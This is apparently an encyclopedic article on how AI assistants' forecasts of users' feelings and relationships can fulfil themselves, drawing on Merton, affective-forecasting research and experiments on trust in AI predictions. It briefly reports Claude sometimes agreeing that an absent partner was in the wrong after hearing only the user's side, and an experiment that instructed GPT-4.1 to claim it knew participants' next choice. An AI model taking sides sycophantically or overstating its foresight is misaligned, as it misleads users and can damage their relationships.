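# Self-fulfilling emotional forecasts by AI assistants

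## What is a self-fulfilling emotional forecast?

An emotional forecast is a statement about how a person will feel or how one of their relationships will go. People have long made such forecasts for one another, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now make them too, because users ask them about partners and moods. A forecast is self-fulfilling if announcing or using it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if doing so makes the outcome less likely. The idea comes from sociology. Psychologists have since studied parts of it in experiments, and machine-learning researchers have worked out some of the mathematics. Few studies appear to have had a chat assistant forecast a user's feelings and then checked what happened, so much of the evidence comes from mood apps, dating sites and psychology experiments.

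Suppose a woman who has lived with her boyfriend for four years asks an assistant, "Will I regret leaving him?" She has described their arguments but little else about the relationship. The assistant confidently replies that she won't regret it and will feel relieved within a few weeks. She probably already had her own guess. Psychologists call making such guesses affective forecasting, and they find that people tend to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect them, which is called the impact bias. The woman leaves, and three months later she tells a friend that she feels relieved.

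The assistant may have read her situation well, or its answer may have helped cause the feeling it predicted. The answer could have done this in at least five ways.

### How the answer could change the outcome

A forecast can fulfil itself most directly through expectation. Someone who expects relief may feel some of it for that reason alone, much as patients who believe they have had a painkiller feel less pain. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) treats this placebo response as a self-fulfilling prophecy, with two qualifications. The patient's own anticipation has to produce the effect, which rules out unconscious conditioning, and the anticipation typically comes from an encounter with someone the patient takes for an expert. A user who trusts a fluent assistant could plausibly take it for one.

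A forecast can also fulfil itself by directing attention. A woman who expects relief will notice the quiet evenings and may overlook the empty side of the bed. Attention can feed doubt too. A member of a forum for relationship-focused obsessive-compulsive disorder, quoted by the technology site Futurism, complained that a chatbot lets sufferers ask questions for hours in search of certainty. Each answer leaves room for another "what if", so they keep thinking about the doubt. One forum post shows that this can happen, but not how often.

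Her own actions probably matter more than either. The reply may be what persuades her to leave. Afterwards, expecting to feel better, she accepts invitations and stops checking his messages, and both could bring relief regardless of what the assistant knew about her. People do report acting on what chatbots tell them. Kim Da-un (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), describes a South Korean survey of 1,110 Generation Z jobseekers in which 70% said they had confided a worry to a generative AI, and 76% of those said they had followed its advice. These are self-reports about advice, so they provide little evidence about forecasts.

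Other people react as well. If she reads the reply aloud during an argument, her boyfriend learns that she has been discussing him with a chatbot and that it predicted she would be happier without him. He may stop trying. Psychotherapists quoted in bdnews24.com's *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026) warn that using a chatbot's words as evidence against a partner creates a two-against-one dynamic. Steven Buchwald, who manages a counselling practice in Manhattan, adds that asking an AI who is right can reassure someone for a while and make reconciliation harder. In another Futurism story, a husband whose marriage broke down over about four weeks describes ChatGPT's responses "compounding" as his wife replied to them. He blames the chatbot, but this is only his side of the story, and nobody knows how those four weeks would have gone without it.

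The last route runs through the name she gives the feeling. After three months she sleeps better, cries on Sundays and is often bored. Is that relief? The assistant supplied the word before she had the feeling, and she may file the whole mixture under it. *Mental AI* (2026), a preprint about systems that act on inferences about people's minds, separates what a person feels from how she interprets and reports it, from what she shows in her behaviour, and from how other people and institutions treat her. These can move separately. In slightly simplified form, two of its equations are:

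*m*ₜ₊₁ = g(*m*ₜ, *a*ₜ, …)

*r*ₜ₊₁ = h(*m*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ, …)

Here *m* is the feeling, *r* is the person's interpretation and report of it, and *a* is the system's response to her. The dots stand for institutional decisions, her surroundings and outside influences. Because *a* appears directly in the second equation, the response can change what she reports without changing the feeling.

The system's private inference is deliberately absent from both equations, because it can affect her only through a reply, a decision or some change in her circumstances. An assistant that silently classed her as ready to leave, and then behaved as before, could not affect her. The assistant doesn't have to state the inference, though. In one of the preprint's examples, a conversational agent infers loneliness and adopts increasingly intimate language, without ever using the word "lonely" to the user. A forecast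 can affect someone in the same unspoken way.

### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which illustrates it with a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is flourishing, with a good share of its assets in liquid form, when a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. The bank's soundness depends on its depositors' confidence. Anxious depositors queue to withdraw their money, the growing queue alarms others, and within two days the bank is insolvent.

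Merton's definition has three parts: a belief that is false at the start, new behaviour that the belief provokes, and an outcome that makes the belief true. He was especially bothered that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof that he was ...", although the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. Another of his examples is closer to emotional forecasts. A student convinced that he will fail an examination worries instead of studying, and fails.

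The requirement that the belief start out false is hard to apply to feelings, because when the woman types her question there may be no fact yet about whether she will be relieved in three months. Biggs meets the same difficulty with a crowd that turns violent after police attack it, since it is hard to say what the crowd was "really" like beforehand. Instead of requiring the belief to be false, he asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. If "yes, you'll regret it" would have left her full of regret, then the forecast of relief helped to fulfil itself, whether or not anyone could call it false at the time. A forecast can also be partly self-fulfilling, as when a reply raises her chance of relief from 50% to 65%.

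Biggs also requires that the outcome actually change. A teacher's high hopes for a pupil are self-fulfilling if they lead to better teaching, and so to a better pupil, but a teacher who only sees brilliance in an ordinary pupil is showing confirmation bias. By that standard, a forecast of relief is not self-fulfilling if a woman only relabels her sadness as relief, even though the forecast looks right. I doubt the distinction is this clear for feelings, since calling a mixed state "relief" may bring some relief.

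Biggs's other condition is that the people involved mistake the cause. British drivers keep to the left because everyone else does, and they know that this is why, so Biggs calls it a convention. The woman who tells her friend that the assistant "saw it before I did" has made this mistake. An emotional forecast can come true without this mistake, since a person may know that a hopeful prediction will lift her mood.

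Merton gave the opposite case only a footnote, calling it a "suicidal prophecy", in which a prediction fails because it changes people's behaviour. For example, the woman is told that she will be miserable on Sunday, so she fills the day with friends and has a decent time. The classification doesn't depend on whether the outcome is welcome, so a gloomy forecast that comes true because it discouraged someone is still self-fulfilling. The same answer can also make its prediction more likely to come true at first and less likely later. The promise of relief "within a few weeks" may lift her mood at first, but if she is still sad in week six, she may decide that the sadness proves she made a mistake and go back to him.

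### Forecasts, readings, advice and "if"

Several other kinds of statement sit close to an emotional forecast, and an assistant can produce all of them in a single reply.

| Kind of statement | Example | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | "You sound worn out by him." | Her feelings now |
| Outright forecast | "You two won't be together by summer." | What will happen |
| Conditional forecast | "If you leave him, you'll feel relieved." | What will follow a stated action |
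| Advice | "You should leave him." | What to do |

Unless the woman has already decided to leave, "Will I regret leaving him?" means "Would I regret it if I left?" Because the "if" is unstated, her question is easily mistaken for a request for an outright forecast. If the assistant answers that she would regret leaving, and she stays because of that answer, nobody will ever find out whether it was correct.

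Recognizing a current emotion can also imply a forecast. "You're falling out of love with him" describes the present, but most people who heard it would draw a conclusion about next year.

An emotional forecast can act as advice, which companies have written rules about. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI gives the example "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and says ChatGPT should not answer it, but should help the user think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. A user who asks whether she will regret the break-up wants much the same verdict. If the assistant tells her she will be relieved, it gives her a strong reason to leave, even though it hasn't said she should. OpenAI's wording covers questions "like" its example, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to requests for predictions.

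### Where people meet such forecasts

Some products make forecasts by design. A mood-prediction app uses a user's past ratings, and sometimes data from her phone, to estimate how she will feel tomorrow. Wearables turn sleep and heart rate into scores for stress or readiness. A stress score is closer to recognition than to forecasting, but a wearer who sees a poor readiness score in the morning may well take it as a forecast of the day. Dating sites that show a compatibility percentage forecast a relationship between two people who have not met.

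General chatbots make forecasts only when the conversation turns that way, so their forecasts are harder to count. The best primary figures cover the broader category of personal guidance. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Roughly 6% of these, or some 38,000, sought personal guidance. Of those, 12% were about relationships, which is about 4,500 conversations, or 0.7% of the filtered sample. Anthropic defined guidance by questions such as "Should I…?" and "What do I do about…?", so the count mixes requests for forecasts with requests for advice and may miss some forecasts.

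Estimates of how often people use ChatGPT for personal advice vary widely. In 2025, OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming analysed 1.5 million conversations. According to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*, they found that 1.9% involved relationship advice, feelings and personal reflection, and called this use "fairly small". Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, relays a *New York Times* report on a document that an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper. It puts life advice at about 15% of conversations. Nearly half of those, or around 7% of all conversations, concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. Use may have grown that much, but the categories may also differ, and OpenAI has not published the document, so the two figures are weak evidence of a trend.

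Surveys count people instead of conversations. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, it was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). A poll by Elon University and *The Washington Post*, reported by Newsday, put the figure at 27% of Americans, but it used a broader definition that included relationship advice, romantic chats, entertainment and company when alone. None of these sources gives a separate figure for people who ask a chatbot how they will feel.

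### Why this differs from a weather forecast

Merton contrasted self-fulfilling prophecies with predictions in astronomy, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. Weather forecasts are similar for present purposes. A forecast of rain leads people to carry umbrellas and may empty a beach, but it doesn't affect whether rain falls or how much a rain gauge records.

The woman has no instrument for checking her forecast, and her own report is often the only evidence of how things turned out. The assistant also had to base the forecast mostly on her account, which gave only her side. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong when it had heard only from the user.

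*Mental AI* gives several possible explanations for why her later report might match the forecast. The system may have detected a feeling that was already there. Its response may have changed the feeling, how she interprets it, or how she expresses it. Or using the system may have affected which evidence was recorded. For example, a woman who went back to her boyfriend after a month might never return to tell the assistant.

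Experimenters can separate some of these histories by randomly giving people different beliefs and comparing the results, which Biggs recommends where feasible. The woman heard only one answer, so her case allows no such comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance. Researchers could learn from such interviews what users did next, but they would still depend on users' own accounts of how they felt. Without a comparison group, they also could not tell how the same people would have felt after a different answer.

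## How well can people and machines predict future feelings?

The woman who asked about leaving her boyfriend had probably made her own guess first, so an assistant's forecast adds something only if it is more accurate than hers. Psychologists have tested such guesses since the 1990s. People are fairly good at predicting which days and events will feel better than others. They are worse at predicting how good or bad something will feel, especially if it is bad, though the size of that error depends a good deal on how researchers ask. Machine forecasts are newer, and most of the alternatives they have outperformed were weak.

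### How a forecasting study works

In a typical study, researchers ask people to rate how they will feel after an event, then to rate how they feel once it has happened. The difference between the ratings is the forecasting error. But researchers can't schedule events such as breakups, and following people until one happens is slow. According to *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors* (2010), researchers have therefore often collected predictions from one group and experiences from another. This can mislead, because people whose relationships have ended may have been less happy in them than people who are still together, and so had less to lose.

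Researchers also have to decide what counts as accurate. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone whose positive feelings usually sit at 50 out of 100, who forecasts 80 and then experiences 60. The forecast is 20 points too high, but the person was right to expect a better day than usual. Absolute accuracy depends on the difference between forecast and feeling, while relative accuracy depends on the correlation between them across days or people. Adding 20 points to every forecast could therefore make absolute accuracy much worse without changing relative accuracy.

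### Why breakups hurt less than people expect

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, reported six studies in which people overestimated how long bad events, including the end of a romance and rejection by an employer, would affect them. In the romance study, people who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one. People whose relationships had ended about two months earlier were significantly happier than the first group had expected to be, according to a summary by Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010). Single people were more accurate when they predicted how happy they would be six months into a new relationship. Their forecasts matched the happiness of people who were in one.

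Gilbert and colleagues listed six possible causes of such errors, and two have dominated the research since. One is focalism. Someone who imagines life after a breakup thinks about the breakup and leaves out the work deadlines and dinners with friends that will also affect her mood. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes a study of college football fans who overestimated how much a win or loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. When the researchers had fans consider what else would occupy them that week, the error shrank but did not disappear.

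The other cause is immune neglect. After a setback, people rationalize, reinterpret and make excuses, and Gilbert and colleagues call these habits a psychological immune system. Because the system works mostly outside awareness, people forget to allow for it when they predict their feelings. It also seems to work best when it goes unnoticed. In the paper's example, a man convinces himself that he never loved the wife who left him, until a friend mentions the 47 love sonnets he wrote her. An assistant that remembers last year's conversations could make the same mistake by reminding a user of what they said then.

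Immune neglect should distort forecasts of bad events only, since people have no similar mechanism for prolonging good moods. The romance study fits this prediction, and so does an election study described in *Time heals all wounds?* (Crawford and Marsh, 2023). A month after the vote, supporters of the winner were about as happy as they had expected, while supporters of the loser were much less unhappy than expected. But the paper also describes students who overestimated how much living in a desirable or undesirable dormitory would affect their happiness, so immune neglect cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence for it was also indirect for years. Hoerger, a researcher at the University of Rochester Medical Center, pointed out that three earlier studies had supported it without directly assessing how participants coped.

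Another cause of error, less well known but important here, is that people sometimes exaggerate a forecast because doing so helps them now. A student who tells himself that failing algebra will ruin his life may skip a party and study. Someone who expects months of grief may be bracing herself. Such forecasts can be useful even when they are badly wrong, so an assistant that corrected them would also remove the benefit.

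The best evidence on breakups comes from *Mispredicting distress following romantic breakup* (2008), in which Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues asked students in relationships to predict their distress after a breakup, then questioned the same students repeatedly. According to Live Science's *Breaking Up Not So Hard, Study Finds*, 26 students reported a breakup within six months and recovered in about ten weeks on average. "It would've taken about double that amount if you'd gone by their predictions," Eastwick told the site.

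A forecast of recovery can go wrong because it starts too high or because it falls too slowly. Suppose, as a simplification, that distress starts at *D*₀ and falls by *k* points a week. It then reaches zero after

*t* = *D*₀ / *k* weeks.

Someone who doubles *D*₀ and gets *k* right will expect recovery to take twice as long. Eastwick and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The students correctly predicted how quickly their distress would fade, but they overestimated their initial distress, which accounted for the entire error.

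That result is hard to reconcile with immune neglect, because people who overlook their own ability to recover should expect their feelings to fade more slowly than they do. Candidates in a study of driving tests did make this mistake. Crawford and Marsh report that they knew their feelings about passing or failing would fade, but vastly underestimated how fast. The two findings may be compatible if coping starts within days, because distress would already be milder when a questionnaire arrived a week after a breakup. The data cover 26 breakups, all among students, so I wouldn't rely heavily on either interpretation.

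The errors were largest among students who were more in love, who thought a new relationship unlikely, or who had played less of a role in ending the old one. The woman with the question would be the one leaving, so her own forecast may be slightly more accurate. But she has lived with him for four years, and a student sample provides little evidence about breakups after that long living together.

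### Did the question cause the error?

Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the overestimation came from how researchers asked their questions. Researchers usually ask people to imagine an event, such as their candidate losing, and predict how happy they will feel "in general" a few days later. They then ask people at that later time how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the event. People may take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think of the loss, in which case their prediction and their later report describe different feelings.

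To test this, they questioned 394 students before and after the 2008 US presidential election, all of whom favoured Barack Obama or John McCain. On a scale from 1 to 9, half predicted how happy they would be in general and half predicted how happy they would be about Obama winning. The wording made no difference to the predictions. Obama supporters expected about 7.5 and McCain supporters about 3.

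The wording of the later question made a large difference. When the researchers asked how happy students felt in general, both groups' predictions proved too extreme, and McCain supporters were much happier than they had expected. When the researchers asked how students felt about Obama's victory, McCain supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted and Obama supporters were slightly happier. The correlation between prediction and experience was 0.89 with the specific question and 0.30 with the general one. The 0.89 is less impressive than it sounds because it pools two groups whose predictions were more than four points apart, so knowing whether one's candidate had won or lost was enough to produce most of the correlation.

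In a follow-up, 200 students reported how they had understood the question. Depending on the wording of the options, 75% or 81% of those who had answered the general version said they thought it was about the election result. Those who understood it that way also predicted more happiness.

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had done much of the original work, rejected the argument in a 2013 reply, *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*. Wording is unlikely to explain everything, because Levine and colleagues themselves cite studies that asked people about the event and still found overestimation. These include the breakup study, where one of the statements was "I am extremely upset my relationship ended", which is clearly about the breakup rather than life in general.

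Focalism could also cause the misreading. Someone who can think only about the election will naturally interpret a general question about happiness as a question about the election. Levine and colleagues anticipated this objection in a study of exam grades. Before the general question, some students were asked how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Neither question asked them to think about the rest of their week, but their predictions still became more moderate. For a disappointing grade, predicted happiness rose from 4.3 to 5.1 out of 9, and for an unexpectedly good one it fell from 8.4 to 7.4. The extra questions significantly reduced the overestimation, though this does not rule out a role for focalism.

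The exam study also shows that an emotional forecast can fail because it gets the event wrong: 77% of the students got a lower grade than they had expected. A student could have known exactly how a B would feel and still been wrong about how he would feel that week, because he expected an A. A conditional forecast, such as how he would feel if he got a B, avoids this problem because it doesn't require predicting the grade.

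For an assistant, which side of the dispute is right depends on which feeling the user is asking about. A few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people in a diary study reported intense anger and sadness about them, yet their everyday moods were no different from before. The woman could likewise be miserable whenever she thinks about leaving and fine on most afternoons, so "You'll feel terrible about it" and "you'll feel fine" could both be accurate.

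In recent studies, people overestimated their future negative feelings more consistently than their positive ones, so the usual summary that people overestimate their feelings is too broad. Patel and Urry (2024) tabulated studies of how intensely people expect to feel in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*. Of the 21 entries that measured negative feelings, people overestimated them in 16 and underestimated them in only two. For positive feelings, people overestimated in six entries and underestimated in six. In all four entries that measured regret, which the woman asked about, people expected more regret than they felt.

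Even apparent exceptions can fit this pattern. In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, Christophe and Hansenne (2021) asked 295 people to predict how they would feel about an event in their own lives four weeks away, such as a grandson's birthday or having to give relatives bad medical news. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), they predicted 7.0 on average and later reported 7.5. Christophe and Hansenne describe this as underestimation and report that it was stronger for negative events. But a higher score means feeling better, so people facing something unpleasant had overestimated how bad they would feel.

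Relative accuracy looks better, but by less than some summaries imply. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Mathieu and Gosling concluded that people misjudge the level of their future feelings but do reasonably well in relative terms. Levine and colleagues give the average correlation between predicted and actual feelings as 0.28 across 16 studies. Squaring that correlation shows that the forecasts, though better than chance, accounted for only roughly 8% of the variation in what people later felt.

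### Ordinary days

People wonder how tomorrow will go far more often than they face an election or a breakup. Moeck and colleagues tested such everyday forecasts on 209 adults in Australia. Each evening for a week, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they expected to feel emotions such as "relaxed", "excited", "sad" and "anxious" the next day. They then answered phone prompts about how they felt up to nine times during the day, and in the evening they rated the day as a whole. They also made one forecast for the entire week before it began.

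The table shows how far the average forecast exceeded the average feeling.

| Forecast | Compared with ratings during the period | Compared with a rating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings tomorrow | 3.3 points too high | 2.1 points too high |
| Negative feelings tomorrow | 5.7 points too high | No significant difference |
| Positive feelings next week | 3.3 points too high | No significant difference |
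| Negative feelings next week | 16.0 points too high | 8.1 points too high |

Next-day forecasts of positive feelings were off by only 2 to 3 points, but the forecast of a bad week was off by up to 16.

In these average errors, forecasts that are too high and too low can cancel out. A person who is 20 points too hopeful on Monday and 20 points too gloomy on Tuesday has an average error of zero. The relative results show how well forecasts tracked the ups and downs of one person's week. When someone forecast positive feelings 10 points above their own usual forecast, they felt about 2.6 points better than usual during the day, or 3.1 by their evening rating. The figures for negative feelings were similar. The forecasts contained information about which days would be better, but on average the actual difference in feelings was only about a quarter to a third of the predicted one.

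Differences between people were much easier to predict. Someone whose forecasts were 10 points higher than another person's typically had about 8 points more positive feeling during the day. People know whether they are generally cheerful, which explains much of why their forecasts look accurate.

Forecasts usually came closer to what people remembered than to what they had reported along the way. Moeck and colleagues suggest that this is because people draw on memory both to forecast a day and to look back on it. Users would therefore look better at forecasting if an app asked how they felt only at bedtime than if it asked throughout the day. The weekly forecasts complicate this, since they predicted who would rate their feelings higher during the week but not who would rate them higher at the end of it. A programming error had left only 157 people in the end-of-week comparison.

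The second study was about unpleasant events. Each morning for two weeks, 69 Stanford alumni and local students named the thing they were least looking forward to that day and rated how it would make them feel, from 1 to 5. In the evening they rated how it had made them feel. They expected 0.16 points more negative feeling than they experienced and 0.15 points less positive feeling. Relative accuracy was better than for whole days. When someone forecast one point more negative feeling than usual, they experienced about half a point more, and for positive feeling the figure was 0.6.

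Small forecasting errors are less surprising for minor events. The average forecast of negative feeling was 1.86 on a scale that starts at 1, which left little room for overestimation. Before people rated their feelings in the evening, the survey also showed them their morning description of the event and asked whether it had gone as expected, which may have brought their ratings closer to their forecasts.

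Neither study can rule out that the forecasts affected the feelings. Moeck and colleagues collected next-day forecasts in the evening partly to stop people from acting in accordance with them, but a night's sleep does little to prevent that. Someone who has just told an app that they expect to feel anxious tomorrow might book a gym class, the paper's own example of how people use such predictions. Every participant made forecasts, so there was no comparison group without them.

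### Borrowing someone else's experience

People who struggle to imagine their own reactions could ask someone who has been through the same thing. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and three colleagues had undergraduates predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some had information about the date itself, and others knew only how another student had reacted to it. The second group made more accurate predictions, and a second experiment, using feedback from a peer instead of a date, gave the same result. Participants still believed information about the event would help them more.

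A report from a stranger predicted people's feelings better than their own imagination working from a description of the event, but the stranger was a fellow student who had been through almost the same thing. A woman leaving her partner after four years has no report that close to her own situation. The nearest equivalent is an average, such as the ten weeks that Eastwick's students took to recover, and it becomes less informative the less she resembles those students.

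A language model is trained on many accounts of breakups, so in principle it could supply this kind of outside view. But people who write about their breakups online aren't a random sample, and someone who recovered in three weeks may never have posted. The speed-dating results don't show whether what a model has learned about other people's experiences is accurate enough to help, so that would need to be tested.

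### Machine forecasts

The simplest machine forecasts use a person's past mood ratings to predict the next ones, as mood apps such as EmotiCal do. Northeastern University's *Can AI help predict how you might be feeling next week?* describes how Joshua Curtiss, a psychologist there, piloted this approach with 34 people who had a diagnosed emotional disorder. Participants rated their contentedness, cheerfulness, sadness and anxiousness five times a day for two weeks, and Curtiss fed the ratings into about half a dozen models, ranging from a person's own average to a neural network. In preliminary results, the individual models predicted feelings about one day ahead better than the whole group's average response did.

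The group average is an easy baseline to beat. In the Australian study, more than half of the variation in daily feelings came from stable differences between people. If Curtiss's patients were at all similar, a model given only each person's usual level of sadness would beat the group average without predicting any change in mood. Beating the person's own average is a harder test, and beating the person's own forecast for tomorrow is harder still. Different models worked best for different emotions, which in a sample of 34 could be partly luck.

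Curtiss is cautious about forecasting further ahead, because he can't know whether someone will get bad news from a doctor in two months. He suggests that forecasts one or two weeks ahead would already be useful. The woman's three months are well beyond that.

A chat assistant usually has a user's words but no series of mood ratings, so its forecasts depend on how much it can infer from words alone. *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting* (Noor, Latif and colleagues, 2026) used short diary essays and lists of feeling words whose writers had rated their own mood. One task was to estimate the writer's mood at the time of writing, and models that read the text did this best. The other was to predict how the mood would change by the next entry, typically a few hours later. The researchers tested these forecasts on 46 people, with one forecast each. The results below are for how pleasant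 the writers felt, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the model used | Correlation with the actual change | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always predicts no change) | 0 | 1.26 |
| Text only | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| Text, the writer's identity and past ratings | 0.32 | 1.37 |
| The latest ratings only | 0.62 | 1.17 |
| A longer history of ratings, without text (the proposed model) | 0.66 | 1.05 |

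The text-only model had a larger average error than a model that always predicted no change. Removing the text from a model that used both text and ratings improved the forecast more than any other modification the researchers tried. Their proposed model beat the no-change baseline by about a sixth and the latest-ratings baseline by less.

Its correlation of 0.66 overstates how much it knew, because changes are partly predictable from arithmetic. Someone who has just given her mood the top rating can only stay there or fall, and someone at the bottom can only rise. If the spread of ratings stays constant and successive ratings have a correlation of *ρ*, then the correlation between the latest rating and the coming change is

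−√((1 − *ρ*) / 2).

Most of the latest-ratings model's apparent foresight is regression to the mean. Noor and colleagues report a *ρ* of 0.337, for which the formula gives about −0.58. A model that only predicts that people will return to normal should therefore score about 0.58, with no information about their lives. The latest-ratings model scored 0.62. For how energetic people felt, the same formula gives 0.62 and the model scored 0.67.

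The text results are also limited because the models processed diaries with DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, and trained on fewer than 3,000 entries. Today's assistants understand text far better and might find clues that DistilBERT missed, such as a mention of tomorrow's job interview. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that an assistant that identifies someone's present mood well can also predict how that mood will change.

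There is less direct evidence about modern language models. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer systems have since overtaken. When rating one outcome at a time, most models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 or more at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway from neutral to the bottom. People in the same task rate gains and losses as about equally intense.

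The answers also depended on what else was in the prompt. When two models rated each outcome separately, they gave even small sums strong ratings, and larger sums added little. When they rated all the outcomes together, their ratings rose almost in proportion to the money. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens with relationships, but if it does, an assistant might give one forecast when a user asks only about leaving and a different one when she asks about leaving and staying in the same message.

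The study didn't test these models' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether they beat any baseline. Marks and Vollberg asked the models to answer in the first person, as participants in a decision-making study, and compared the overall pattern of their answers with human results. They conclude that where the patterns differ, a model's ratings are unreliable stand-ins for human forecasts. They leave for later research whether the ratings would change if a model had to predict a particular user's feelings.

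## Does being told how you will feel change how you feel or act?

An inaccurate forecast can still affect someone. In experiments, people have believed invented predictions about themselves, and some have given up money because they thought an AI had already predicted their choice. Effects on feelings are harder to establish. False feedback about stress or sleep often changes how people say they feel, but usually the only evidence that the feeling itself changed is what they say. People's feelings can also move away from the forecast when they notice that an experience doesn't match what they expected.

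### Who believes an AI's predictions?

People are unlikely to act on a forecast they dismiss, so it matters what makes them believe one. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, had 238 people fill in questionnaires about astrology and personality and play a simulated investment game. Each person then read predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers had made up all the predictions, which were favourable for a randomly chosen half of the participants and unfavourable for the rest.

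Participants rated the predictions from 1 to 7 for validity, reliability, usefulness and how personal they seemed. Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found them convincing. In their statistical model, a favourable AI prediction scored 5.1 for validity among women with bachelor's degrees, the reference group. A prediction from personality psychology scored about the same, and one from astrology scored 0.66 points lower. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, which puts an unfavourable AI prediction at about 3.9, just below the midpoint of the scale. The conclusion that people found the predictions convincing therefore applies only to favourable ones, and even a favourable AI prediction scored only about 4.2 for reliability.

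If the same is true of relationships, the woman who asked about leaving her boyfriend would find "you'll feel relieved" more credible than "you'll regret it", even if the assistant had equally good evidence for both.

People who believed the AI's predictions also tended to believe those from astrology and personality psychology. People who scored one standard deviation above average on either belief in the paranormal or positive attitude to AI rated the AI's predictions roughly 0.4 points more valid. People interested in investing were more easily convinced, and conscientious people less so. The researchers had expected analytical thinkers to trust the AI more than astrology, but found no clear evidence that thinking style mattered.

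Some of the link between AI and astrology may come from the method, because the same people rated all the predictions on the same scales, and people who rate one thing generously tend to rate others generously too. The experiment also measured belief but not behavior. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, the master's thesis that grew out of this work, Lee (2024) proposes a further experiment on whether believing an AI's prediction changes what people do.

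### Giving up a sure dollar

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested how people behave when they think an AI has already predicted their choice. They adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A participant sees two boxes. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. She can take both or only Box B.

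The experimenters tell her that an AI system has already predicted what she will choose. Box B contains $3 if the system predicted that she would take only that box, and is empty if it predicted that she would take both. She doesn't know the prediction, and her choice can't change what is in the box.

| Her choice | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
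| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Whatever the AI predicted, taking both boxes pays a dollar more. The case for taking only Box B depends on the AI usually being right. People who take only Box B will then usually find $3, while people who take both will usually end up with $1. If *p* is the probability that the AI predicts correctly, the average payoffs are:

Only Box B: 3*p*

Both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − *p*)

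The first is larger when *p* is above 2/3. This is evidential reasoning, in which the participant treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. In causal reasoning, she considers only what her choice can still change, which favours taking both boxes.

In the first study, of 200 participants, 41% took only Box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had decided the contents. In the second, of 601 participants, the share was between 42% and 45% with an AI and 15% with a random generator. Combining the two, Naito and Shirado calculate that the AI multiplied the odds of taking only Box B, and so giving up the sure dollar, by 3.39. Odds are the share who did something divided by the share who didn't, so this doesn't mean that 3.39 times as many people gave up the dollar. The percentages give odds ratios of about 2.0 for the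 first study and 4.3 for the second, and 3.39 is a weighted average of the two.

No AI actually made any predictions. In the first study, the supposed prediction was always "only Box B", so everyone who left Box A behind lost a dollar.

Before making their choice, some participants in the second study had a conversation with GPT-4.1, which asked about a recent purchase and their attitude to risk. It had been instructed to finish by describing their personality and telling them that it knew what they would do next. The conversation made no significant difference to their choices. Of the people who had it, 42% took only Box B, compared with 45% of those who had only read that an AI system would predict their choice.

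It is less clear why people gave up the dollar. On average, participants thought the AI would predict their choice correctly 62% or 63% of the time. That is better than chance but below two-thirds, so even evidential reasoning would favour taking both boxes. People who took only Box B were not significantly more confident in the AI than people who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how closely they expected their actions to match their intentions, but they could not reliably measure this for each person. Some participants seem to have been trying to beat the AI's prediction rather than trusting it. They thought the AI would predict that they would play safe, so they did the opposite.

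A third study put the choice into everyday situations. In one, a job applicant has interviewed with a company that makes offers only to people it predicts won't interview elsewhere. The company has made its final decision but hasn't announced it, and another company now offers her an interview. Declining it is equivalent to leaving the sure dollar. Across three such scenarios, people made the equivalent choice in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made a prediction, 36.6% when human experts had, and 10.6% when nobody had. The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by making this choice. Human experts influenced them more than the AI did, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on anything unique to AI.

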